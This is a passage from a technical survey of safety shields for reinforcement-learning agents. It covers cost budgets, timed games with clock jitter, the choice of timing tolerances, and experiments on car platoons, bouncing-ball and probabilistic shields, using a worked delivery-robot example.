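Several recent shields for learned agents also keep a running budget. They have to assume or estimate the cost of finishing because they don't solve a game first.

The shield in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) starts blocking costly actions only when the budget has run out, so the paper's evaluation measures how often runs exceed their budgets instead of proving that they never do. For the delivery robot, blocking actions only then would be too late. If the robot commits at 0.6 and the traffic system picks lane A, the cost reaches 16 at x = 1.9, just before the door opens, and the robot cannot stop it from rising further.

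*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the budget into limits for single steps. If an action would cost more than the current limit, the shield replaces it with a fallback action. The limits add up to the budget plus a tolerance, so the total cost stays within that sum. The proof assumes that a fallback action within the limit always exists. This is hard to guarantee when the environment is hostile, but solving the game establishes it.

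*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no model. It replaces the value with a neural network's learned estimate of the lowest remaining cost. If the agent's plan would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. This bounds the average discounted cost, with an error that depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The limit is meant to apply to the average. In the paper's example with a limit of 0.5, the best policy takes a risky action half the time, and some of its runs cost more than 0.5. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a whole episode, which also depends on the error of a learned estimate. The budget in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of breaking a rule, not an accumulated cost.

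These methods suit tasks for which nobody can write down a reliable model.

### Learning within a worst-case time limit

*On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) starts from the same kind of game but puts the hard limit on time. UPPAAL Tiga first computes the most permissive strategy that meets the time limit whatever the environment does. A learning algorithm then simulates runs that use only permitted moves, keeps those with the lowest cost, and adjusts its choices towards them.

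A most permissive strategy exists here because David and colleagues assume that every infinite run takes infinite time. An infinite run therefore misses the deadline at a definite moment, so meeting the deadline is a safety property. Charging for every loop likewise makes staying within a cost limit a safety property. Their own method lowers the average cost without setting a cost limit.

In their example, the first step of a process takes between 0 and 100 time units, and the whole process must finish within 210. After the first step, the controller has three options:

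| Option | Longest duration | Average cost | Permitted if the first step took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the process to finish | 100 | 380 | any time |
| Action a | 120 | 270 | at most 90 |
| Action b | 140 | 160 | at most 70 |

Without a deadline, the controller would always choose b, for an average cost of 160 and a worst-case time of 240. Tiga's default strategy always waits, which meets the deadline at an average cost of 380. If all durations of the first step are equally likely, choosing the permitted option with the lowest average cost gives 0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204. Three versions of the learning algorithm found strategies with simulated average costs between 203.7 and 206.3, in 31 to 43 seconds.

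They also generated larger scheduling problems at random and imposed the tightest deadline that Tiga could guarantee. The table gives average costs, using the best of the three learned strategies in each case.

| Problem | Random permitted moves, with deadline | Learned, with deadline | Learned, without deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,966 | 2,765 | 2,213 |
| Second | 8,059 | 6,307 | 3,642 |

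Guaranteeing the deadline in the worst case raised the lowest average cost by 25% in one problem and 73% in the other. But even with the tightest possible deadline, learning reduced the cost by 30% and 22%. The delivery robot has no freedom with the tightest budget, because it makes its only decision before the environment moves. In a longer task, the environment rarely makes the worst-case move every time, and the agent gains some slack whenever it doesn't.

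### Weighing performance against interference

Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, do not set a hard limit. Their shield reads each command from the learned controller and decides whether to change it. One score measures how badly the system performs and another how often the shield interferes. The shield minimises

λ × interference + (1 − λ) × bad performance,

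averaged over the long run, where the designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. To find the best shield, they solve a game in which the controller is the opponent and the surroundings behave randomly. The solution is a table with one command for each combination of state and proposed command.

This kind of shield has been tested on simulated traffic lights with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The shield for a junction tracks the number of cars in each of its four queues, up to a limit. It took minutes to compute and takes up about 60 kB, compared with about 3 MB for the controller.

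- For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10% of the commands. Above about 0.5, interference was so expensive that it never intervened.
- With λ = 0.4, it reduced total waiting time even in the kind of traffic the controller was trained for. The gains were larger in rush-hour traffic, which the controller had not seen in training.
- One badly trained controller worked well for about half of a simulation and then left the main road on red permanently. With the shield, 20 changed commands were enough to keep traffic moving.

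The last result shows how a shield can restore progress without a rule requiring it, because long queues made the score worse. Waiting at the charging station adds nothing to the cost, so there is no such signal there.

Avni and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to the simplified model of the junction, not to the actual traffic. The guarantee also concerns the long-run average, which a single delivery of any cost would barely change, so this design does not replace a budget. It is useful when each change to the agent's commands has its own cost. The permission rule, by contrast, treats all permitted moves alike and intervenes only when the budget requires it.

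### Pushing an agent towards its goal

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with goals that an agent must eventually reach, or return to again and again. Its shield works with agents that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield first computes which actions are unsafe, which ones the agent may take only finitely often, and which groups of actions lead towards the goal. Unsafe actions get probability 0. For each group that leads towards the goal, a counter records how often the agent could have taken one of the group's actions but did not. The shield adds γ times the counter to the probabilities of those actions, rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, and removes any action whose probability is no higher than a threshold θ.

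At the charging station, suppose the agent switches modes with probability 0.99 and leaves with probability 0.01, and let γ = θ = 0.1. The probability of leaving is no higher than θ until the agent has switched twice, so the shield at first removes that option and the first two switches are certain. After n switches in a row, where n is at least 2, the probability of another switch is

0.99 / (1 + 0.1n).

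This is just under one half after ten switches. It reaches 0.1 after 89, so the shield removes the option and the robot has to leave. The method also limits the number of free moves, but it applies increasing pressure first, and the operator can change γ at run time. Anand and colleagues proved that agents with this shield meet their long-term goals, and that suitable settings can make the loss of reward as small as desired, under some conditions on the model.

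They tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grid worlds, with 100,000 steps in each. A robot collected rewards in one area and had to keep returning to another. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the required area much more often than a baseline robot whose actions were only made more random. They used their own baseline because the tools behind the closest earlier shields, including Avni and colleagues', were not available. Raising γ led to more visits and lower rewards, especially when the two areas were far apart. They also tested the shield on landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad, but published recordings and no success rates.

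| Design | Guaranteed on every run | Improved on average | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajdarów and colleagues | Battery never runs out; goal stays reachable | Cost of reaching the goal | Planning algorithm |
| David and colleagues | Goal within a time limit | Cost | Learned strategies |
| Avni and colleagues | None | Performance and interference | Learned traffic lights |
| Anand and colleagues | Safety; goal reached eventually | Reward | Learned policies |
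| Permission rule with at most K free moves | Goal within a cost budget | Whatever the agent optimises | No experiments |

Anand and colleagues' shield could complement the permission rule, because the shield limits neither time nor cost and the rule does not stop an agent from circling at no cost. The shield's counters would steer the agent away from the charging station, and the permission rule would check each move against the budget. The counter returns to zero once the robot leaves the station, so circling there would not reduce its freedom in the aisle. A designer would still have to prove that the moves favoured by the counters are always within the budget, or let the fallback strategy take over when they are not.

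## Allowing for imprecise timing

In the model, the delivery robot commits at exactly x = 4/3. A real robot receives the command at about that time and starts moving a little later. With a budget of 16, the shield lets the agent commit at any time from 1 to 1.75. If the robot can move up to 0.1 time units early or late, a commitment planned for 1 can take effect at 0.9 and lead to a cost of 16.5. The designer can prevent this by letting Max choose the timing error as part of the game.

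### Where the error comes from

Bouyer, Markey and Sankur (2013), in *Robustness in timed automata*, attribute timing errors to measuring errors, imprecise clocks, and programs that run for longer or shorter than expected. In a shielded robot, errors arise in this order along the control loop:

1. *Clock.* A digital clock advances in ticks and runs slightly fast or slow. A drift of 50 parts per million adds up to 3 ms in a minute. The error in the reading starts again from nearly zero when the shield resets the clock.
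2. *Sampling.* The controller reads its sensors once per loop, so it can notice an event up to one loop late.
3. *Inference.* The agent's network takes time to choose an action, and this time varies with the load on the processor.
4. *Shield.* The shield has to look up a value and check the proposed action.
5. *Actuation.* The command travels to a motor or brake, which takes time to respond.

Drift does more harm in models with several clocks than in a one-clock model, which has no second clock to drift away from. *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability* (2010) cites Anuj Puri's discovery that clocks drifting apart, however slowly, can take a timed automaton into states it could not otherwise reach. The differences add up as the automaton repeats a loop.

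### Jitter as a choice for Max

In the robust semantics, Min proposes a delay t and a transition, and Max changes the delay to any value between t − δ and t + δ. The new clock value and the cost are computed from the changed delay. Max's own delays are exact. Min sees the actual clock reading afterwards and can account for the error in later moves.

There are two versions, which differ in when Min's guard has to hold:

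- In the *conservative* version, the guard must hold at every moment to which Max could shift the action.
- In the *excess* version, it must hold only at the intended moment. The action goes ahead even if the shift takes the clock outside the guard.

Suppose a guard is x ≤ 2 and δ is 0.1. In the conservative version, Min can aim for 1.9 at the latest. In the excess version, Min can aim for 2, and the clock may then reach 2.1. Min can never use a guard of x = 2 in the conservative version, because any shift in timing violates it.

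A shield usually needs the conservative version, because most guards describe physical requirements. If the gripper must hold a box for 2 s before the robot lifts it, the excess version would allow a lift after 1.9 s. The conservative version amounts to narrowing each of Min's guards by δ at both ends, so the intended moment must satisfy 3.1 ≤ x ≤ 4.9 instead of 3 ≤ x ≤ 5.

Some papers instead let Max delay Min's action by between 0 and 2δ. This is equivalent, since Min can propose every action δ earlier. It is also closer to how hardware behaves, because commands take effect late rather than early.

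### The robot with jitter

If the robot aims to commit at t, the actual moment lies between t − δ and t + δ. Lane A costs most if the robot commits early, and lane B costs most if it commits late. The worst cases are

- lane A: 21 − 5(t − δ) = 21 − 5t + 5δ
- lane B: 9 + 4(t + δ) = 9 + 4t + 4δ

and they are equal at t = 4/3 + δ/9, where both come to 43/3 + 40δ/9. The best aim moves slightly later because being early costs 5 per unit of time and being late only 4.

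Both worst cases must stay within the budget of 16, so t must lie between 1 + δ and 1.75 − δ.

| δ | Best aim | Guaranteed cost | Permitted aims with B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 14.33 | 1 to 1.75 |
| 0.05 | 1.339 | 14.56 | 1.05 to 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.344 | 14.78 | 1.1 to 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 1.356 | 15.22 | 1.2 to 1.55 |
| 0.375 | 1.375 | 16 | 1.375 only |

Above δ = 0.375, no strategy can guarantee a cost of 16.

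This calculation assumes that only the commitment has jitter, for example because the opening door itself triggers the robot's passage. If the robot times its passage by the clock, it has to aim for 2 + δ to be sure the door is open, and may go through as late as 2 + 2δ. This adds at most 20δ to the cost in lane A and at most 2δ in lane B. The guaranteed cost becomes 43/3 + 130δ/9, or 15.78 for δ = 0.1, and the permitted aims shrink to between 1.5 and 1.6. Jitter adds most to the cost where the rate is high, so a sensor on the door would help this robot more than a faster way of committing.

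Resetting the clock stops errors from building up in its reading, but their effect on the cost remains. If one budget covers ten deliveries in a row, a jitter of 0.1 on each commitment raises the guaranteed total by 4.4.

A solver needs one extra step to include jitter. Suppose Min is in a location with rate c, and let m(x) be the cost of taking a transition at reading x, including the value afterwards. Set m(x) to infinity where the guard does not hold. If an action can take effect up to 2δ late, the solver replaces m(x) with

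max over 0 ≤ s ≤ 2δ of ( c·s + m(x + s) )

and then calculates the best wait as before. Monmege, Parreaux and Reynier (2024), in *Synthesis of Robust Optimal Real-Time Systems*, prove that for games without loops, as many rounds of this calculation as there are transitions on the longest path give the exact value. For the robot with δ = 0.1, the best moment to send the command is 1.244. The command takes effect between 1.244 and 1.444, and the midpoint is the 1.344 in the table.

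The shield's permission rule must use the values from the game with jitter and hold at every moment when a command might take effect. The proof that the total stays within the budget still works, because the jitter is now one of Max's moves.

### A fixed jitter or a vanishing one

So far δ has been a fixed number, but much of the theory studies the limit of the value as δ tends to 0. Monmege and colleagues show that the value never falls as δ grows, so this limit is a lower bound on what any real machine can guarantee. If the limit is above the budget, better hardware won't help. If it is below the budget, some positive δ is small enough, but the designer can't work out which from the limit alone.

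For the robot, the limit is 14⅓, the same as the value without jitter. In other games, even the slightest jitter makes a large difference. *Reaching as Cheap as Possible in 1-Clock Robust Weighted Timed Games* (Bertrand, Gautrin and Parreaux, 2026) gives an example in which Max first waits at rate −1 until x = 1 at the latest. Min then chooses between two exits at rate 0, one with weight 1 and guard x ≤ 1, the other with weight 3 and guard x ≤ 2.

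- Without jitter, Min can always use the first exit, even at x = 1. Waiting only lowers the cost, so Max moves at once and the value is 1.
- With jitter, Max can wait until x = 1. Any shift would now break the first guard, so Min has to use the second exit, for a total of −1 + 3 = 2.

Without the second exit, the value with jitter would be infinite. A designer should therefore look for places where the environment can hand over control at the very end of a guard, and extend those guards by at least 2δ if the real system allows it.

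These are the main results on computing the value with jitter:

| Games | Version | Fixed δ | Limit as δ tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more clocks | Excess | | Undecidable |
| No loops, any number of clocks | Conservative | 2-EXPTIME | Decidable |
| Divergent, any number of clocks | Conservative | 3-EXPTIME | Decidable |
| One clock | Excess | Computable | |
| One clock | Conservative | | 2-EXPTIME |

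Bouyer, Markey and Sankur proved the first undecidability result in *Robust Weighted Timed Automata and Games* (2013), using ten clocks. *Revisiting Robustness in Priced Timed Games* (Guha, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) reduced the number to five. Monmege and colleagues (2024) proved the results for divergent games, in which every loop has a total weight clearly above or below 0. They assume that clocks have an upper limit and, for the limit problem, that no configuration has the value −∞.

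Guha and colleagues also obtained the one-clock result for a fixed δ. An ordinary one-clock game can't express fixed jitter directly, because limiting Max's shift to 2δ requires a second clock. They instead give some of Max's locations a minimum and maximum stay, and adapt the method of removing the location with the lowest rate to these games. When the clock passes a whole number, the construction keeps the fractional part, so a reading of 1.03 becomes 0.03, preserving the effect of the jitter. The resulting ε-optimal strategies are memoryless and have finitely many clock intervals, so a shield can store them. The result allows negative rates if no loop can have a negative total.

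A shield needs one clock, the conservative version and a fixed δ, a combination that the table leaves open. Monmege and colleagues translate the conservative version into the excess version by having Max check the guard immediately after the shift. They use an extra clock to make the check immediate, but an urgent location would do the same, so Guha and colleagues' theorem should also apply to the conservative version. For a game without loops, such as the robot's, the calculation above is enough.

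### How the 2026 proof works

Bertrand and colleagues reduce the limit problem for one clock to an ordinary one-clock game. They start from the idea that very small jitter matters only when it blocks a move, as in the example with two exits.

They build a game from several copies of the original, numbered from 0 up to the clock's upper limit. In copy a, the clock is at least a, and Min no longer has any transition whose guard ends at a or earlier. When Max moves without resetting the clock, Max can either stay in the same copy or move at exactly x = b and go to copy b. The second option represents using jitter to block Min. Max sometimes should not use it, because waiting until x = b may lower the cost by more than the block raises it. A reset leads back to copy 0.

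Without jitter, the value of this game equals the limit value of the original game if the clock starts at 0 or at a number that isn't whole. The robot's clock runs to 2, so its game would have three copies.

The method takes doubly exponential time. One exponential comes from the number of copies, since a six-digit limit can require a million copies, and the other comes from solving the game. Bertrand and colleagues expect but have not proved that far fewer copies are enough and that the problem is in PSPACE, which would make it no harder than the problem without jitter.

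The theorem covers negative weights, as long as the clock has an upper limit and no configuration has the value −∞. But the proof relies on Monmege and colleagues' 2022 algorithm for arbitrary weights, so it has the same apparent gap described in the section on exact solutions. The proof also assumes that a single limit on the length of runs holds for every ε, and the refund game from the opening section is a counterexample. A limit that grows as ε shrinks would probably be enough. Neither problem affects games with non-negative weights, because the copies keep the original weights and the older algorithms can solve them.

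### Strategies that no machine can execute

*Almost ASAP Semantics* (De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin) describes timed automata that force a controller to act twice in every time unit, once at the start and once shortly afterwards. The gap between the two actions is half a unit at first and halves with each new unit. If the unit is a second, the two actions in the tenth second are less than a millisecond apart. The controller still takes only finitely many actions in any finite time, so a rule that forbids infinitely many does not exclude it.

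*Timed Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu, 2010) gives a game that the controller can win with some jitter in every action, but not with a fixed amount, however small. The controller alternates for ever between two locations, with at most 1 time unit between visits to the first and more than 1 between visits to the second. The time left for the return trip therefore shrinks in every round. A controller that becomes more and more precise can continue for ever, but with a fixed jitter of 0.01 the time runs out within about 100 rounds.

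With one clock, strict guards cause a similar problem. In the opening section's example, Min had to spend some positive time at rate 10 before moving to a location with rate 1, and the value of 1 required an arbitrarily short wait. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the environment ends the run at x = 1. Min has to aim for a wait of more than 0.05, because the shift could reduce a shorter one to nothing. The actual wait can then exceed 0.1, which raises the value to 1.9. Aiming for 0.051 guarantees 1.909, and a machine with that jitter can carry out this strategy.

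Allowing for jitter makes each action executable but does not limit how quickly actions follow one another, so the designer must also add a minimum delay between actions, at least as long as one pass through the control loop. If every move by Min resets the clock, the guard x ≥ m enforces a minimum delay of m, after allowing for jitter. Without resets, enforcing a minimum delay generally requires a second clock, but the designer can instead give successive actions separate windows, such as 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 for the first and 3 ≤ x ≤ 4 for the second. Both methods only remove options from Min, so the guarantee remains valid.

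### Choosing δ

The designer first needs the shortest and longest delay at each stage of the loop. The following figures are invented for a robot whose time unit is one second.

| Source | Shortest delay (ms) | Longest delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift and ticks | −4 | 4 |
| Sampling | 0 | 10 |
| Agent's inference | 5 | 40 |
| Shield's check | 1 | 2 |
| Actuation | 20 | 46 |
| Total | 22 | 102 |

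The procedure is then:

1. Measure each stage and the whole loop with an independent clock, under the heaviest load the robot will face. The shield's own clock cannot reveal its own drift.
2. Put a time limit on the agent. If it has not answered within 40 ms, the shield treats this as a decision to wait and ignores the late answer. The 40 ms is then a design figure instead of the longest time that happened to occur in testing.
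3. Send every command early by the midpoint of the total, here 62 ms. Half the spread, here 40 ms, is the smallest possible δ.
4. Add a reserve for delays that the measurements missed, for example 10 ms, and solve the game with δ = 0.05.
5. If the guaranteed cost is above the budget, reduce the largest source of variation or raise the budget.

A δ that is too large makes the guarantee pessimistic but not wrong. For the robot, 0.05 raises the guaranteed cost by only 0.22.

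Commands can be sent early only if the shield knows the intended moment in advance. After an unexpected event, the robot's first response can come 22 to 102 ms later, so the model must not let Min aim for a moment less than 62 ms after the event.

Planning ahead also reduces the jitter. If the agent picks the time of its action in advance and a hardware timer sends the command, the time spent on sampling, inference and checking no longer affects the jitter. The clock and the actuator still add a total delay of 16 to 50 ms, and the smallest δ falls from 40 to 17 ms.

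De Wulf and colleagues prove a rule for a simple control program that repeatedly reads the clock, checks its inputs and takes at most one transition. They first check that the controller stays safe even if it reacts up to Δ late and its guards are wider by Δ. The program is then safe too, provided that

3 × (longest loop time) + 4 × (clock tick) < Δ.

A 10 ms loop with 1 ms ticks needs a Δ of more than 34 ms. Running the agent's network inside the loop could lengthen the loop to 50 ms, and Δ would then have to exceed 154 ms. The rule covers safety properties but not costs, and it leaves out the actuator, so it cannot replace the measurements.

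While the robot runs, the shield should log the intended and actual time of every action. A single difference greater than δ shows that δ is too small. Slack below ε after a permitted move is a second sign, because in theory this never happens. Suppose the designer assumed δ = 0.1, and a commitment intended for 1.65 takes effect at 1.8. The cost so far is then 9 and the value at the junction is 7.2, so with B = 16 the slack is −0.2. If the traffic system happens to choose lane A, the delivery still costs only 12, so the guarantee's failure can't be detected from the final cost.

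## Testing shielded controllers and finding errors in the model

The proof that a shield guarantees safety applies to the model. Tests must measure how much the shield reduces the agent's performance and check whether the model matches the machine. The published experiments on timed shields mostly measure performance, in simulators that behave as the model assumes.

### Car platoons

Bloem and colleagues trained an agent to drive every car in a platoon except the leader, which picks its accelerations at random. At each time unit, a car can brake at 2 m/s², keep its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s², up to a speed of 20 m/s. The agent gets more reward for keeping the cars close together and loses reward if a gap shrinks to 5 m or grows beyond 200 m. A test run lasts 2,000 time units unless a crash ends it. Bloem and colleagues tested agents without a shield, with a post-shield added after training,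 and with a post-shield during both training and testing.

| Cars | Crashes, no shield | Average run length, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

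The shielded agents never crashed, while the unshielded two-car agent crashed in about 70% of its runs and the unshielded ten-car agent in 98%. These rates are based on 1,000 simulations, the number given in the text. The caption of the published table gives 10,000, but the run lengths fit only the smaller number. If the two-car agent had crashed 703 times in 10,000 runs, at least 9,297 runs would have lasted the full 2,000 time units, and the average run length would be at least 1,859, which is higher than the reported average.

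Crashes do not rise steadily with the number of cars because each platoon size had its own separately trained controller, and some turned out better than others. The six-car agent never crashed without a shield, but a thousand clean runs only limit its crash rate to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and only for a leader that drives at random. If a time unit is one second, a leader that goes from a standstill to full speed and back must accelerate ten times in a row and then brake ten times in a row. A random leader does this about once in 3.5 billion attempts. The shield accounts for this case, which a thousand test runs would almost certainly miss. Bloem and colleagues observed that the unshielded agents exploited the low risk by driving closer than the shield would permit.

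Adding the shield after training earned more reward than using it throughout, at every platoon size. It also earned more than using no shield in three of the five cases, partly because a crash ends the run and the agent stops collecting reward. Bloem and colleagues say more experiments are needed to explain the difference between the two shielded agents. Koenighofer and colleagues noted that a post-shield's corrections can confuse training, which is one possible reason.

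A pre-shield avoids this problem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with a pre-shield in grid worlds, including one where an adversary tries to catch the agent. It concludes that the shield let the agent learn its task without having to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture. These grid worlds have no timing, and the paper compared its agents with ones trained without any shield, so the result does not contradict the platoon experiment. A designer should try both arrangements.

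### Shields computed from simulations

A platoon's physics was simple enough to express as a timed game. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, describe how COSHY, UPPAAL's grid-based shield tool, handles systems where this is impractical. The tool follows the method of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023):

1. Pick evenly spaced sample states in each cell of the grid, and simulate every action from each of them until the next decision.
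2. Record which cells the simulations reach.
3. Solve the resulting finite safety game backwards.

In the main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. Every 0.1 seconds the player can try to hit the ball, which works only if it is at least 4 m above the ground. The ball loses a random part of its speed when it bounces, and the shield must prevent it from coming to rest. An agent trained only to use as few hits as possible never hit the ball, so all 10,000 test runs were unsafe. An agent trained under the shield made about 35 hits in 120 seconds and kept the ball moving in all 10,000 runs.

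| Model | Cells | Time to compute the shield | Regions after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

Brorholt and colleagues found no unsafe run in 10,000 for any of the four models. For the ball, their tool calculates from this, with 99% confidence, that the probability of an unsafe run is at most 0.053%. (The table caption gives a minimum safety of 99.47%, apparently a misprint for 99.947%.) The compression merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions, so that the shield fits on a small controller. A better choice of variables can reduce the number of cells even more. When they described the ball by its energy instead of its height, a technique from *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), the shield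 needed only 1,300 cells and took 5 seconds to compute.

The random walk is most similar to the delivery task. The player must cover a certain distance before time runs out, and chooses between a fast, high-cost step and a slow, low-cost one. The shield enforces the time limit, and the controller learns to reduce the cost.

These shields depend on which outcomes the simulations reached. For the voltage converter and the random walk, the tool ran 20 simulations of each action from each sample state. Twenty simulations miss an outcome with a probability of 1% about 82% of the time, although simulations from neighbouring states may include it. The 2023 method sampled random outcomes systematically, but someone had to set this up by hand for each model. The solver for a one-clock game avoids these gaps because its curves cover every clock reading, but it cannot represent the motion of a ball.

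### Agents that learn when to act

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studies the agent's side of the problem by adding clocks to reward machines, which are finite automata that set an agent's reward according to what has happened so far. The agent picks a delay along with each action, and the machine can penalize waiting or reward acting within a given window.

In one task, a simulated taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, visit a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within another 15. An agent rewarded only for completing the whole task did not learn it reliably. It learned to complete the task when given intermediate rewards for meeting each timing condition. This suggests that a designer should reward the agent for acting within the shield's time windows rather than rely on the final cost alone.

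Roy and colleagues also compared ways of representing time. In a small example, the agent has to wait more than 0 but less than 1 time unit. A delay of 0.1 gives a total reward of 11.13, but an agent limited to whole-number delays can get at most −3.7. One of their methods therefore also lets the agent act just before or after a whole number of time units. With this method, learning stayed manageable even on the largest problem, where the agent visited fewer than 3,000 of the 23 million combined states and finished in 84 seconds.

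Choosing only times near whole numbers can suit an agent that optimises an average, as it would for the delivery robot, but it does not suit a budget shield. With a budget of 15, the robot may commit only between 1.2 and 1.5, and no time in that window is near a whole number. The agent could never commit by itself, so the shield would have to take over in every run. Time steps of 0.2, which Roy and colleagues also tested, give the agent two permitted times, 1.2 and 1.4.

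Their experiments had no shield and no limit on worst-case cost. The platoon shield limits distances, and Brorholt and colleagues' shields exclude unsafe states. None of these experiments tests a limit on accumulated cost proved with a one-clock game, and all of them ran in simulation. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents shields intended for practical robots, proves that they can always find a safe action, and tests them on a navigation problem and a multi-agent particle environment. A simulator built from the same model as the shield cannot reveal an error in that model.

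### Where the model can be wrong

The proof behind a verified shield covers the model and not the machine, which is the main objection to such shields. The delivery robot shows how much damage a small error in the model can do. With a budget of 16, the shield allows the robot to commit between t = 1 and t = 1.75.

Suppose the door sometimes opens at x = 2.3 instead of 2, and the designer left this out of Max's moves. If the robot commits at 1.5 and gets lane A, the delivery costs 7.5 in the aisle, 8 in the lane and 1 at the door, for a total of 16.5, which is over budget. If it gets lane B, the total is 15.3, which is within budget, so nobody would notice the error from the cost. Adding the late opening to the model raises the game's value from 14.33 to 15.83 and shrinks the permitted window to between 1.6 and 1.675.

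Now suppose the door is punctual but the rate in lane A is 12 instead of 10. The shield still permits committing at t, but the cost in lane A can reach 25 − 7t, which is 18 at t = 1. The designer can protect against this error by using the highest plausible rate in the model. Here, a model with rate 12 has a value of 14.82, only 0.48 more than before.

The shield also needs an independent measurement of the cost so far, such as a reading from an energy meter. If it calculates the cost from the model's rates, its record will match the model however wrong the rates are.

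A wrong location is harder to deal with. Suppose the robot commits at x = 1 and enters lane A, but a sensor reports lane B. The remaining cost is 11, but the shield uses lane B's value of 8 and computes a false slack of 3. If the task let the robot collect another parcel on the way for a cost of 2, the shield would permit it and the delivery would cost 18. The fault models in Bloem and colleagues' recovering shields do not help here, because they describe cases where the agent, rather than the shield, has lost track of its state.

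If the sensor cannot distinguish two locations, the shield can use the higher of the two values. This works for the lanes because the fallback instruction in both is to wait for the door. Where the instructions differ, the designer has to choose one that works in both locations and use its worst-case cost, which may be higher than either value.

The model can also leave out a variable. Brorholt and colleagues let users omit variables from the grid to save computation, but warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. For the robot, omitting the battery's temperature might have this effect if a cold battery makes driving use more energy.

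### Estimating the model from data

Measuring the real system can reduce these errors. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this for environments that behave randomly with unknown probabilities. It samples what happens after each action and calculates a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst probability in that range. For instance, if 3 out of 100 attempts fail, the 95% range for the failure probability runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the shield assumes about 8.5%.

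The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. Shields that treated the observed rates as exact often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate, although their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the required level, and their agents earned less at first but caught up as more samples narrowed the ranges. In one version of Pacman, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The experiments measured each safety rate over only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the assurance about rare failures comes from the proof.

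The same approach suits rates and durations in a timed game. The designer measures them under varied conditions, adds a margin to the extremes, and lets Max choose any duration within the resulting limits. Data are much weaker evidence for a missing move, because, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, 299 attempts without a given transition rule it out with 95% confidence.

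A hostile environment's moves have no minimum probability, so a possible move may go unseen for a long time. The door might open on time for a year and then open late every day after a software update. Observations can therefore show that Max needs another move, but removing one requires a physical or technical reason, such as a spring that opens the door when its motor fails.

### Accepting a small risk

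If a designer gives Max every conceivable move, the game's value may exceed any reasonable budget. One response is to accept a small probability of failure. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that if the permitted probability is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can, in every model, both keep failures within that limit and avoid interfering with any agent that already respects it.

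In their example, the permitted probability of failure is 50%, and the agent is equally likely to be sent left or right. Each side offers a safe action and a dangerous one that leads to certain failure. An agent that takes the dangerous action on only one side fails half the time, which is acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides always fails. When an agent chooses the dangerous action on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. If the shield permits the action, it must block the dangerous action on the right, which interferes with an agent that is dangerous only there.

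A budget that applies to each run does not have this problem, because whether one delivery stays within 16 does not depend on what would have happened in another.

Heck and colleagues built shields that always keep the failure probability within the limit and permit more as they record more of the agent's choices. They compared them with older designs on a corridor, a power-management problem and two simulated drone deliveries. For a drone agent that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%, the results were:

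| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Blocks every avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Blocks single actions above a risk threshold | 24% | 100% |
| New shield, built during operation | 16% | 54% |
| New shield, built from earlier records | 20% | 66% |

The threshold shield failed because each action looked acceptable alone, but the risks added up. A cost shield that checked each step against a fixed limit, without counting the total, would fail the same way. Even in the slowest case, the new shields handled about 700 decisions per second, including the simulation, which is fast enough for many controllers.

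These shields assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right, so they address excessive pessimism but not errors in the model. A designer who does not know the probabilities would have to combine these shields with ranges like those in the robust shields. Neither kind of shield uses a one-clock game.

### When no shield exists

If the game's value exceeds the budget, the designer needs to know why. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a search for the shortest series of environment moves that breaks the specification.

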